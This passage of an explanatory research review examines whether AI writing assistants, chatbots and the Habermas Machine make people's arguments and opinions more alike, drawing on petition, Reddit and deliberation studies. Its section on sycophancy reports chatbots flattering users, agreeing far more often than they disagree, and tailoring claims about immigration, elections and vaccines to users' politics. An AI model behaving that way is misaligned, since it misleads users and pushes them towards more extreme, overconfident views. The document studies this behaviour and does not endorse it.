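Bhat and colleagues sorted the posts into 20 topics, such as addiction, loneliness and contact with friends. If a writer had seen a suggestion about a topic, the odds that their post covered it were about four times as high. The odds that they covered it in words they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. If 20 per cent of the town's residents would mention the fumes in a letter without help, multiplying their odds by four would raise that to 50 per cent.

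These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because its suggestions depended on what people had already typed. Someone who began by writing about loneliness was likely to see a suggestion about loneliness. Comparing the two versions of the assistant avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People with the critical version wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with the favourable version wrote more about worldwide connections.

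Bhat and colleagues also report that people with an assistant covered a narrower set of topics than people who wrote alone. They base this on a plot that places similar sentences close together, not on a statistical test. Each version of the assistant argued for one side, so some clustering is expected. The groups using the two versions clustered on opposite sides of the plot, and together they may have covered almost as much as the people without an assistant. The range of public debate would be at greater risk if everyone used the same version.

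### How much people edit

Writers could keep their own arguments by editing the AI's text. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They asked 1,501 British adults about three political proposals each. For every proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a new paragraph based on the rating, the list or the participant's own paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

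Participants edited only 23 per cent of the AI's paragraphs, and usually changed very little. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better.

When the AI's only information about a participant's opinion was a rating, such as 80 out of 100, it had to supply every reason itself. Participants still left more than 70 per cent of these paragraphs unchanged. Similarly, a resident who cares about fumes could approve a letter whose argument is based on house prices.

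People might edit more carefully outside the study. Participants had already expressed each opinion in three forms, and the final text had no consequences for them, so some may have just wanted to finish. They also wrote their own paragraphs before seeing the AI's, so the study does not show which reasons they would have thought of if they had read the AI's first.

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing who had written them. On 22 of 29 measures, the writers seemed more alike when they used AI. One reason is that AI changed readers' impressions of weaker writing more. Writers who seemed least confident when they wrote without AI gained about 18 points for confidence on a 100-point scale when they used it, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3.

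Readers also found the AI versions much more informative, by 23 points. So each paragraph may have contained more reasons even though the writers seemed more alike, as happened in the town when every resident added the chatbot's three arguments. But the ratings measure impressions of the writer and the text, so they don't show whether the reasons became more alike.

In one follow-up, Röttger and colleagues warned some of 669 new writers that AI could distort how they came across, for example by making their opinions seem more extreme. The warnings did not make them edit more. In another follow-up, the researchers generated several drafts and automatically chose the one closest to the writer's own stance. This roughly halved the exaggeration, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 49 per cent of cases, down from 59 per cent. Companies that compete for users therefore have little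 reason to adopt this method.

### AI on a petition site

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened when Change.org, the largest online petition site, added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access in early October 2023. For internal reasons, the company did not launch the tool in Australia until late December, so the researchers could use Australia as a comparison for eleven weeks.

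Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in Australia from the change in the countries with the tool. The Australian change represents what would have happened anyway. For example, if petitions became more similar by 0.070 in the countries with the tool and by 0.014 in Australia, the tool's estimated effect would be 0.070 − 0.014 = 0.056. This estimate is valid only if all four countries would have changed in the same way without the tool. Trends in petition style and success were roughly parallel before the tool appeared, which supports that assumption.

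The researchers compared 237,020 petitions from before the tool existed with 42,111 from the eleven weeks. They left out the six months in between, when the company was testing the tool on some users.

| | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words |
| School grade needed to read it | 8 | +1.5 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 |
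| Share with at least 10 signatures | 39% | −5.3 points |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points |

Petitions became 49 per cent longer and 23 per cent more similar on this measure. The share of titles containing "implement" rose from under 1 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent, and titles became slightly less concrete.

By mid-December, the researchers' detector flagged 68 per cent of new petitions in the countries with the tool and 28 per cent in Australia, which didn't have the tool but where people could still use ChatGPT. The estimates therefore show the effect of building AI into a site's writing page when people already use AI elsewhere.

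The tool did not make petitions more successful. The share of petitions with ten signatures fell, and this fall is statistically significant in the main analysis but not when the calculation of uncertainty treats each country as a single unit. Comments also fell, but not significantly in either analysis.

Poor writing does not seem to be the reason. Graduate students rated a sample of petitions, and the average persuasiveness score rose from 2.46 out of 5 before the tool to 3.12 afterwards. Corpus and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may lack local knowledge, that readers may distrust text that sounds like AI, or that people may do less to promote a petition they did not really write. They have not tested these explanations.

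Individual petitioners changed how they wrote, so the shift in style was not simply due to different people writing petitions. People who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions made the second 39 per cent longer, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for people whose access did not change.

The number of people writing petitions did not detectably change either. If the tool had attracted people who find writing difficult, they might have added arguments that nobody else would make. Instead, AI drafts seem mostly to have replaced petitions that people would have written anyway, so arguments were more likely replaced than added. But Corpus and colleagues did not count arguments, so they cannot show that any disappeared.

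The similarity measure compares every pair of petitions from the same country and week, regardless of topic. A petition to keep a street open and one to save a swimming pool share few arguments, even if they sound similar. The mix of topics hardly changed, so much of the rise in similarity probably reflects wording and structure. Comparing only petitions about the same issue would better show whether their arguments have also become more alike.

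### How comment length can look like homogenisation

In August 2026, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago reported that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals had not. Three months later, Liu replaced the paper with *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026), a reanalysis of the same 6,056,593 comments from two political forums. Liu found that the original result came from changes in comment length.

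The mistake happened in several steps:

1. An embedding model turns each comment into a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow. The similarity of two comments is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
2. Liu originally used a model called DeBERTa, which its developers had not trained to compare meanings. Nearly all its arrows point in roughly the same direction, so even two randomly chosen comments score about 0.92.
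3. A comment's arrow is the average of the arrows for its words and parts of words. In a long comment, the peculiarities of individual words tend to cancel out, just as the average of many dice rolls tends towards 3.5. Long comments therefore look more alike, whatever they are about.
4. Conservatives' comments in the conservative forum shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Their similarity fell along with their length and then levelled off.
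5. The analysis fitted a straight line to the similarity scores from before December 2022 and extended it. It treated any later rise above this line as a possible effect of ChatGPT.

These invented figures show how the last step goes wrong.

| Year | Words per comment | Similarity | Fitted line | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 110 | 0.940 | 0.938 | |
| 2020 | 75 | 0.932 | 0.934 | |
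| 2021 | 60 | 0.928 | 0.930 | |
| 2022 | 60 | 0.928 | 0.926 | |
| 2023 | 60 | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.006 |
| 2024 | 60 | 0.928 | 0.918 | 0.010 |

Nothing changes after 2021, but the early drop in length keeps the line falling, so the analysis finds homogenisation in 2023 and more in 2024.

Two tests show how strongly comment length affected the original measure. When Liu cut the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10, their average similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904, a drop eight times the size of the effect in the original paper. In a companion study, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, from any month and either political side. Although this removed the content of the original discussions, 81 per cent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals remained.

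Liu's corrected analysis used an embedding model designed to compare meanings. Liu also sorted the comments into five groups by length, compared comments only within each group and averaged the results. The apparent effect on conservatives fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Liu then repeated the analysis with more than two thousand other dates in place of ChatGPT's launch. About 40 per cent of them produced a larger difference between conservatives and liberals than the launch date did.

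The corrected result depends somewhat on the starting year. If the data begin in 2021 instead of 2019, comments in the conservative forum do become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but more so among its left-wing members than its conservative ones. The analysis also covers whole forums, so if few members wrote with AI, the average could stay much the same even if the AI-written comments were repetitive.

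The same measure can also falsely show homogenisation when texts get longer. Liu and Shu studied answers on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. On two technical sites, answers grew slightly longer after ChatGPT appeared and the measure again showed homogenisation, but random answers of the same length reproduced the whole effect.

Major news can also make public debate more uniform. Liu and Shu found that Reddit comments became more alike during big political events because more people were discussing the same subject. The comments returned to normal within about six weeks.

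Some evidence of homogenisation holds up under these checks. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser ran an experiment in which some people received a story idea from AI before writing a short story. Liu and Shu later analysed the 293 stories with three embedding models. On all three, the stories by people who received an AI idea were still more alike than those by people who didn't.

Correcting similarity scores can also introduce an error. One common correction subtracts the average arrow from the arrow representing each text, then stretches what remains to a standard length. The stories with AI ideas were close to the average, so subtracting it left little of their arrows, and stretching what remained exaggerated small differences. After this correction, these stories wrongly appeared less alike than those written without AI.

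### Does length explain the petition result?

Liu and Shu list the petition study among those that changes in text length could have distorted. They reviewed 12 studies of change over time and could not confirm that any had adjusted similarity for length. Comparing countries does not solve this problem for the petition study, because the tool lengthened petitions only in countries where people could use it.

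Length probably doesn't explain the whole rise. Corpus and colleagues used an OpenAI embedding model that gave pairs of petitions an average similarity of only 0.240 before the tool appeared, so the model doesn't seem to share DeBERTa's tendency to make nearly all texts look alike.

Results for other models give a rough estimate of how much length could matter. Liu and Shu tested two models designed to compare meanings. When they shortened the Reddit comments, one model's scores hardly changed, while the other, BGE, gave an average similarity of 0.452 at 10 words and 0.612 at 150. If OpenAI's model were as sensitive to length as BGE, and each doubling of length had the same effect, lengthening petitions from 110 to 164 words would raise their similarity by about 0.024, less than half of the 0.056 that Corpus and colleagues found. This estimate is not a substitute for testing the petitions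 themselves, because embedding models differ so much that longer texts can score as less similar.

The petition data could provide a better test. The tool did not significantly change the length of petitions about government and politics. If those petitions also became more alike, length would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers could also compare petitions of similar length, as Liu did with the Reddit comments.

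News events are less of a concern. The eleven weeks included the aftermath of Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, which coincided with the largest jump in similarity in the liberal Reddit forum. But Australians were following the same news, so subtracting the change in Australia should remove most of its effect.

The evidence suggests that AI drafts made petitions more alike in wording and structure, though how much is uncertain. The Reddit data show no comparable effect that can be attributed to AI. Neither study shows whether the number of distinct arguments fell.

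### When AI text becomes common knowledge

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes a feedback loop that could reduce variety over time. Models favour common ways of writing and thinking, and people who use them begin to do the same. If developers then train new models on what those people publish, common patterns could become even more common.

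Whether rare arguments disappear depends largely on where people get their arguments. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 letters about the town's street mention the last bus. A model trained on those letters mentions the bus half as often and writes 30 per cent of the new letters each year.

If the people who write the other 70 per cent keep mentioning the bus as often as before, the number of letters that mention it falls to 8.5 per 1,000 in the first year and settles at about 8.2. The argument survives because the porter and other night workers still have trouble getting home. If people instead repeat arguments as often as they appeared in the previous year's letters, the number falls by 15 per cent every year. After ten years, 2 letters in 1,000 mention the bus.

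In the economist Andrew Peterson's model of "knowledge collapse", people face a similar choice. They can search the full range of knowledge or use an AI source that is easier to use but underrepresents rare knowledge. If they rely too heavily on the AI source, the community's knowledge narrows. People who recognise the value of rare knowledge and make the effort to find it can slow or prevent the collapse.

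Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested their "lock-in hypothesis", the idea that models and their users reinforce one another's existing beliefs. They simulated this feedback loop and examined records of how people used OpenAI's GPT models. Diversity in the records fell after new versions appeared, which fits the hypothesis. But people may have started using the new versions for different tasks, so the timing alone does not show that the feedback loop caused the drop.

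Researchers have observed individual parts of the loop. In the co-writing experiment, people took up topics that the assistant suggested, and Sourati and colleagues cite studies in which training models on AI-written text made the models' output less diverse. The evidence that the whole loop steadily narrows public debate comes mainly from theoretical models and simulations. There is some evidence against a rapid collapse, since Wright and colleagues found that range grew in most models while AI-written text was spreading online.

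The design of writing tools can affect how many arguments people draw from their own lives. By early 2026, some visitors to Change.org's home page could start a petition only with the AI tool. Corpus and colleagues suggest requiring people to write more about their cause before the AI writes a draft. A night worker who has to explain why the street matters is more likely to mention the last bus than one who types "keep the street open" and accepts whatever the AI writes.

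## Do people's views become more alike after talking with an AI or through one?

People whose letters sound alike may still disagree, so AI's effect on their opinions is a separate question from its effect on their writing. In one large experiment, private conversations with ordinary chatbots shifted people's opinions in the same direction but didn't bring them closer together. In some other experiments, chatbots that researchers had told to challenge people's views made those views less extreme. Disagreement also fell somewhat when an AI wrote statements for a group to agree on.

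### Shifting together without converging

Suppose four residents rate their support for closing the main street from 0 to 10. The table shows their ratings at the start and after two events. The spread is the standard deviation.

| | Ratings | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| After a joint discussion | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 | 1.6 |
| After separate chats with an AI | 2, 5, 8, 9 | 6 | 2.7 |

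The average rises by one point in both cases, but the residents become more alike after the discussion and less alike after the chats.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured both the average and the spread of people's views. It compared the effect of chatbots with that of four earlier Deliberative Polls on the same proposals. It used the polls as a standard because people who disagree about which way opinion should move may still agree that the polls are a fair process.

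The 4,088 American participants each talked with one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. A randomly chosen quarter talked about travel, and the rest discussed one of 12 policy topics, which covered 65 proposals in all. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44 per cent of the people who had them said their views had changed.

Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. Conversations about travel had no such effect, so discussing policy seems to have mattered. Half the topics were about how chatbots should behave, but the pattern also held for American political questions such as taxes and voting.

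The spread of opinions behaved differently. The table gives the changes on a scale from 0 to 10.

| | Deliberative Polls | Chats about policy |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinions | −0.13 | +0.11 on politics, +0.10 on chatbots |
| Gap between the average Democrat and Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

It is safer to conclude that the chats did not bring people together the way the polls had than that they drove people apart. The increase in spread was small and did not differ significantly from the change among people who had talked about travel. Poll participants also spent hours with people who disagreed with them, so they had more opportunity to move closer together.

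Participants rated some of the six chatbots as much more enjoyable and compelling than others, but all six had very similar effects on opinion. This could be because the models offer similar arguments. People's opinions may therefore shift in the same direction even if they use different companies' chatbots.

A *Financial Times* analysis quoted in beSpacific's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* gives more reason to expect convergence. It found that chatbots nudged hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions, and that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved people towards the centre-left while Grok moved them towards the centre-right. Hewitt and colleagues found no narrowing of views after a single chat, but people who use a chatbot for months might respond differently.

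### Chatbots that agree with their users

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may fail to bring people together because of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They did not test this explanation, but other research has found evidence of sycophancy. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early chatbots 333 opinionated statements adapted from tweets. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed.

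*AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok using software that posed as users of different political leanings without stating those leanings. Both chatbots tailored what they told these users about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Because the users were simulated, the audit does not show how the tailoring affects people's opinions.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues tested how sycophantic chatbots affect people in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, some people discussed gun control with a chatbot that the researchers had told to validate their views, and others with one that questioned them. A control group discussed cats and dogs. The later experiments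 added abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics and also used newer models.

The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones made them less so. Participants still preferred the validating chatbots and considered them unbiased, but saw the questioning ones as highly biased. Someone who prefers a chatbot and considers it unbiased is unlikely to look for the arguments it has left out.

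In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts supporting the participant's side, and others only expressed agreement. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while the agreement was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. This fits persuasive arguments theory, in which groups polarise because of the arguments their members hear.

Sycophancy could therefore make arguments more alike while driving opinions apart. A chatbot might give every supporter of the street closure the same three reasons for it and every opponent the same three reasons against it. The two camps would then move further apart, but people within each camp would increasingly repeat one another.

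### What people ask

The questions people choose to ask also influence what they hear. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had Americans research a controversial topic, such as student debt, and write a short essay about it. In the first study, 115 people used either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. Both systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. A second study added chatbots biased towards or against each user's existing view.

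The researchers measured how far people's questions leaned towards their own side. If someone asks five questions, three favouring their view and two favouring the opposite view, the lean is 60% − 40% = 20 points. They measured the sentences in the essays the same way. A positive attitude change means that people moved further, on a six-point scale, in the direction they already leaned.

| | Search engine | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot on the user's side | Chatbot on the other side |
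|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of questions | 1.5 | 15.6 | 42.9 | 12.3 |
| Lean of essays | 35.4 | 34.8 | 51.7 | 15.6 |
| Change in attitude | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

People asked the neutral chatbot more one-sided questions than they asked the search engine, but the difference was modest in absolute terms. They asked about three and a half questions each, so a lean of 15.6 points means roughly half a question more for their own side than for the other. Chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than search engine users' essays, probably because the chatbot drew on balanced documents whatever they asked.

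Search engine users could be selective later, when choosing which results to open. Of their clicks on articles that took a side, about 58 per cent went to articles they agreed with. Of the time chatbot users spent reading answers that took a side, about 60 per cent went to answers they agreed with. Clicks and reading time are not directly comparable, but the figures suggest that some of the selection happens at a different point.

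However, when the participants later read one new article from each side, chatbot users' agreement with the two articles differed by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 among search engine users. Using even a neutral chatbot may have made people less receptive to the other side's article.

The chatbot that took the other side did little to change people's questions or attitudes, but its users wrote more balanced essays than the neutral chatbot's users did. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and the comparison was not fully randomised because the neutral chatbot's users came from the first study. Even so, the result suggests that a chatbot can widen the range of reasons people use without persuading them.

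### Chatbots that argue back

Experiments with chatbots that argue back have found that people can learn new arguments without changing their views, and can also change their views after learning hardly any. For example, a resident who wants a street closed might learn three good reasons against closing it and still want it closed. Another might change sides after hearing a single reason and be unable to give any others.

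Researchers at the University of Copenhagen gave 3,303 people in Britain and the United States counterarguments that GPT-4 had tailored to their political beliefs. The Decoder's *Respect instead of sarcasm* reports that the share of high-quality replies rose by 9 percentage points when the counterargument was respectful, by 6 when it gave evidence and by 5 when it showed willingness to compromise. When a counterargument combined every favourable feature, the share of constructive replies rose from 24 to 47 per cent. People became more open to other perspectives, but their opinions barely changed.

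*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* found a larger change of opinion. The experiment, with 811 people, compared a chatbot that encouraged moderate views on American support for Ukraine with one that confirmed participants' existing views. The moderating chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points relative to the confirming one, and the effect lasted a month. Participants also reported understanding people with different views better, and persuasion worked particularly well when they had learned something new. But Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that confirm people's views make those views more extreme. If that happened here, part of the difference comes from the confirming chatbot increasing polarisation.

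In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people benefit more from hearing the opposing case or from having to make it. They assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own opinion on a political issue. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The table compares the chatbot and essay groups, in standard deviations.

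| | Person argues their own side, chatbot argues against it | Person argues against their own side, chatbot defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the other side on the issue | 0.43 more | No clear difference |
| Understanding of the other side's perspective just afterwards | 0.74 higher | 0.53 lower |

The chatbot helped when it supplied the opposing case. When people had to make that case themselves, the chatbot gave them reasons to keep their original opinion, which may be why they did better without it. A collaborative tone reduced this disadvantage. Hruschka and Appel (2026) likewise found that people showed more intellectual humility after talking to an opposing chatbot that listened actively.

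People who had argued against their own side with a chatbot became slightly more inclined to consider others' perspectives between the first session and a second one two weeks later. This may be a delayed benefit of playing devil's advocate, but the result needs replication because Zhu and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and the comparison group had only ten people.

People's feelings about their opponents can also change while their own opinions stay the same. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers measured, on a 100-point scale, how much more warmly participants felt towards their own party than the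 other.

The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party was 5.3 points smaller when the chatbot belonged to the other party but agreed with them than when it belonged to their own party and agreed. It was 3.1 points smaller when the chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed. The first reduction came mostly from people warming to the other party. The second came mostly from people cooling towards their own, which is hard to describe as greater understanding of opponents. Neither conversation changed how extreme their positions on the issue were, and the effects on feelings were gone when measured again at least a month later.

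Participants had the highest-quality discussions when the chatbot disagreed with them, because they responded more to what it had said and explained themselves more fully. But they were also least willing to have another conversation of that kind, so a company that wants people to return to its chatbot has a reason to avoid such conversations.

### How the Habermas Machine works

An AI can also pass ideas between people who disagree. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It looks for a statement that everyone in a group can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with groups of about five people:

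1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing their opinion on a question and usually their reasons for it.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and selects the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
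5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the opinions, the first winner and the critiques to write revised statements, which it selects in the same way. The participants rank these too, then choose between the first winner and the best revision.

The election favours statements that many people find acceptable. Suppose the system is choosing between three statements about the street: close it (A), keep it open (B), or close it at weekends and run a late bus (C). It predicts these rankings for five residents.

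| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residents | A | C | B |
| Two residents | B | C | A |
| One resident | C | A | B |

Only one resident likes C best, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to B, so C wins. If one statement beats every other head-to-head, the system's voting rule, the Schulze method, always selects it.

Tessler and colleagues tested the machine on British adults, with 5,734 participants across all their experiments. In one test, 75 groups compared its statements with those of a human mediator. The mediator was a participant who had some training and was promised a bonus for winning. People preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The result does not show that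 the machine would outperform a professional mediator.

The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. They might have liked it only because they had worked on it for longer, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revisions ignored the critiques. Participants preferred the revisions that used the critiques.

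### Did the groups become less divided?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 60 − 40 = 20, one that splits 4–1 scores 60, and a unanimous one scores 100. The score rose by about 8 points on average. Since a change from 3–2 to 4–1 adds 40 points, the rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

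Reading other people's opinions did not produce this effect on its own. In 75 further groups, participants rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement score did not change. Opinions did seem to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so the shared statement may be the cause, rather than anything special about AI.

Participants said they had moved closer to the group in 30 per cent of discussions and had not changed their view in 60 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current opinion better than what they had originally written. If five residents each sent the council that statement instead of their own paragraphs, the council would receive one set of reasons rather than up to five.

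Separate groups also moved in the same direction. In an online citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to reflect the British population used the machine to discuss nine questions over three weeks. Opinion shifted consistently on five of them. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

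The groups may have moved in the same direction because participants found the same considerations convincing, or because the machine's statements favoured one side. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards a position more often when the statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. But that test covers only the positions in the statements. The statements could take a central position in every group and still emphasise the same few reasons, which might move all the groups in the same direction.

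### Does a search for agreement hide dissent?

A mediator who wants everyone to sign a statement has a reason to leave out whatever divides them. The simulated election can make this worse because it counts how many people prefer a statement, but not how strongly. If four residents slightly prefer the version that leaves out the last bus, it wins 4–1, however much the bus matters to the porter.

The critique stage gives people in the minority a chance to object. To test whether these objections had any effect, Tessler and colleagues used software to score how strongly each text agreed or disagreed with a proposal. From these scores they calculated how much weight minority views had in the group statements. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

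Suppose that, on a line from 0 (keep the street open) to 1 (close it), the majority's opinions are at 0.8 and the minority's are at 0.2. Giving the minority's opinions a weight of 0.29 puts the group statement at 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.58. The machine therefore gave the minority slightly more than its proportional influence.

This is good evidence that the machine doesn't simply follow the majority, but it concerns viewpoints rather than arguments. A revision could move from 0.63 to 0.58 by adding that the council should proceed carefully, without mentioning the bus. Outside judges found that the machine's statements captured the majority's perspective better than the human mediators' statements did, but found no significant difference in whether they included the minority's view.

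The participants' own opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. Some who moved may have heard a better argument, while others may have given way to the larger group. In the small Delft experiment described earlier, an AI that sought common ground left two of four groups more extreme, so this kind of AI may need to be used with particular care in one-sided groups.

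Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can describe a range of opinions rather than a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. This is close to meta-consensus, in which people agree about which considerations matter without agreeing on what to do. But the experiments measured people's positions and their approval of the statements, which don't show whether people could explain one another's reasons.

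The participants also never spoke to one another so, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge, they may have missed the chance to build relationships. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. A builder who reads about "transport concerns" may take them less seriously than one who hears the porter describe walking home at two in the morning.

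### Summaries of what the public said

A related problem arises in consultations with thousands of contributions, because officials may read only a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise such contributions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well a summary represented them. The researchers trained a small model on these ratings to predict how well a summary represents a given opinion, then used it to score the 18 language models.

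To look more closely at minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. They defined minority opinions in two ways: those whose writers thought they differed from most Americans' opinions, and those that software identified as unusual. On tariffs, the software compared only opinions on the same side, so it picked out uncommon arguments for a shared position. One respondent, for example, supported tariffs because they restart conversations about race.

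Scores run from 0 to 1. The last column converts the difference into points on the five-point scale people used for their ratings.

| Lower score for | Difference | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| People who felt in the minority, on tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.6 |
| People who felt in the minority, on AI | about 0.02 | about 0.2 |
| Unusual texts, on tariffs | 0.03 | about 0.2 |
| Unusual texts, on AI | 0.04 | about 0.3 |
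| Randomly chosen texts | 0.001 to 0.002 | about 0.01 |

The random comparison shows that the small size of the minority groups does not explain the differences. The differences are modest on average, but the loss for some opinions could be much larger. If one unusual opinion in ten dropped from a score of 0.6 to 0.3 because the summary omitted it, and the other nine were unaffected, the average would fall by only 0.03.

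The people who felt in the minority and the people who made unusual arguments were largely different, with an overlap of less than 10 per cent. Many who felt in the minority had written fairly common things, often hesitantly, and many with unusual arguments did not think of themselves as unusual. An organiser who only asks people whether they feel outnumbered would therefore miss many rare arguments.

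There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, the scoring model's judgements correlated with people's at only about 0.48, though this was much better than general-purpose language models did, and it may handle unusual opinions badly. Second, the researchers did not test human summarisers, who might neglect minority views just as much when condensing 1,000 opinions.

The quality of the summaries improved as the models were given more opinions, but levelled off at about 100. A town with 1,000 responses might do better to split them into batches, have a model list the distinct arguments in each, and merge the lists, keeping every argument that appears even once.

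### When less disagreement is a good sign

If the builder drops an objection to closing the street, the agreement score rises by the same amount whatever the reason. The builder may have learned that a late bus would get the porter home, and be able to explain both why the bus matters and why some shopkeepers remain opposed. Or the builder may have accepted a well-written statement that does not mention the bus.

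Organisers could tell whether less disagreement reflects understanding or loss by measuring each participant's argument repertoire before and after. It suggests understanding if the repertoires have grown, particularly in reasons for views the participants reject, and if the remaining dissenters recognise their objections in the final text. It suggests loss if the repertoires have shrunk or become more alike, or if an objection that someone still holds has disappeared from the text.

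The Habermas Machine already collects much of what this would require. Participants write their reasons at the start and critiques in the middle, so they would only need to write their reasons again at the end. Organisers could also publish the critiques next to the final statement, with the number of people who made each one. The council could then read the porter's objection even if it was missing from the revised statement.

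## Should an argument count if nobody taking part holds it?

When the porter objects to a group's statement, the council knows whose objection it is and can ask the porter about it. If a bot makes the argument about the last bus instead, the argument may have come from a survey of night workers, or a language model may have written it though nobody in the town believes it. Some theorists and psychologists think an argument loses much of its value when nobody present holds it, while others think a good reason is equally good whoever gives it. Who is right depends largely on the kind of argument.

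### Sincere and assigned dissent

In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says people should hear opposing arguments from those who "defend them in earnest", not only from their own teachers, who add refutations. Believers put their case most persuasively, and they can also reply. Mill asks how anyone can know that an answer is satisfactory if the objectors get no chance to show that it isn't. The council might answer a bot's argument about the last bus by promising taxis, but only someone who works nights can report whether the taxis come.

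The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person account of the research, describes two experiments. In the first, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low sum. The messages each participant read seemed to come from the other three members, but the researchers had written them in advance.

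Two of the supposed members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had met the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides evenly, while those who had met the devil's advocate listed more thoughts defending the position they already held.

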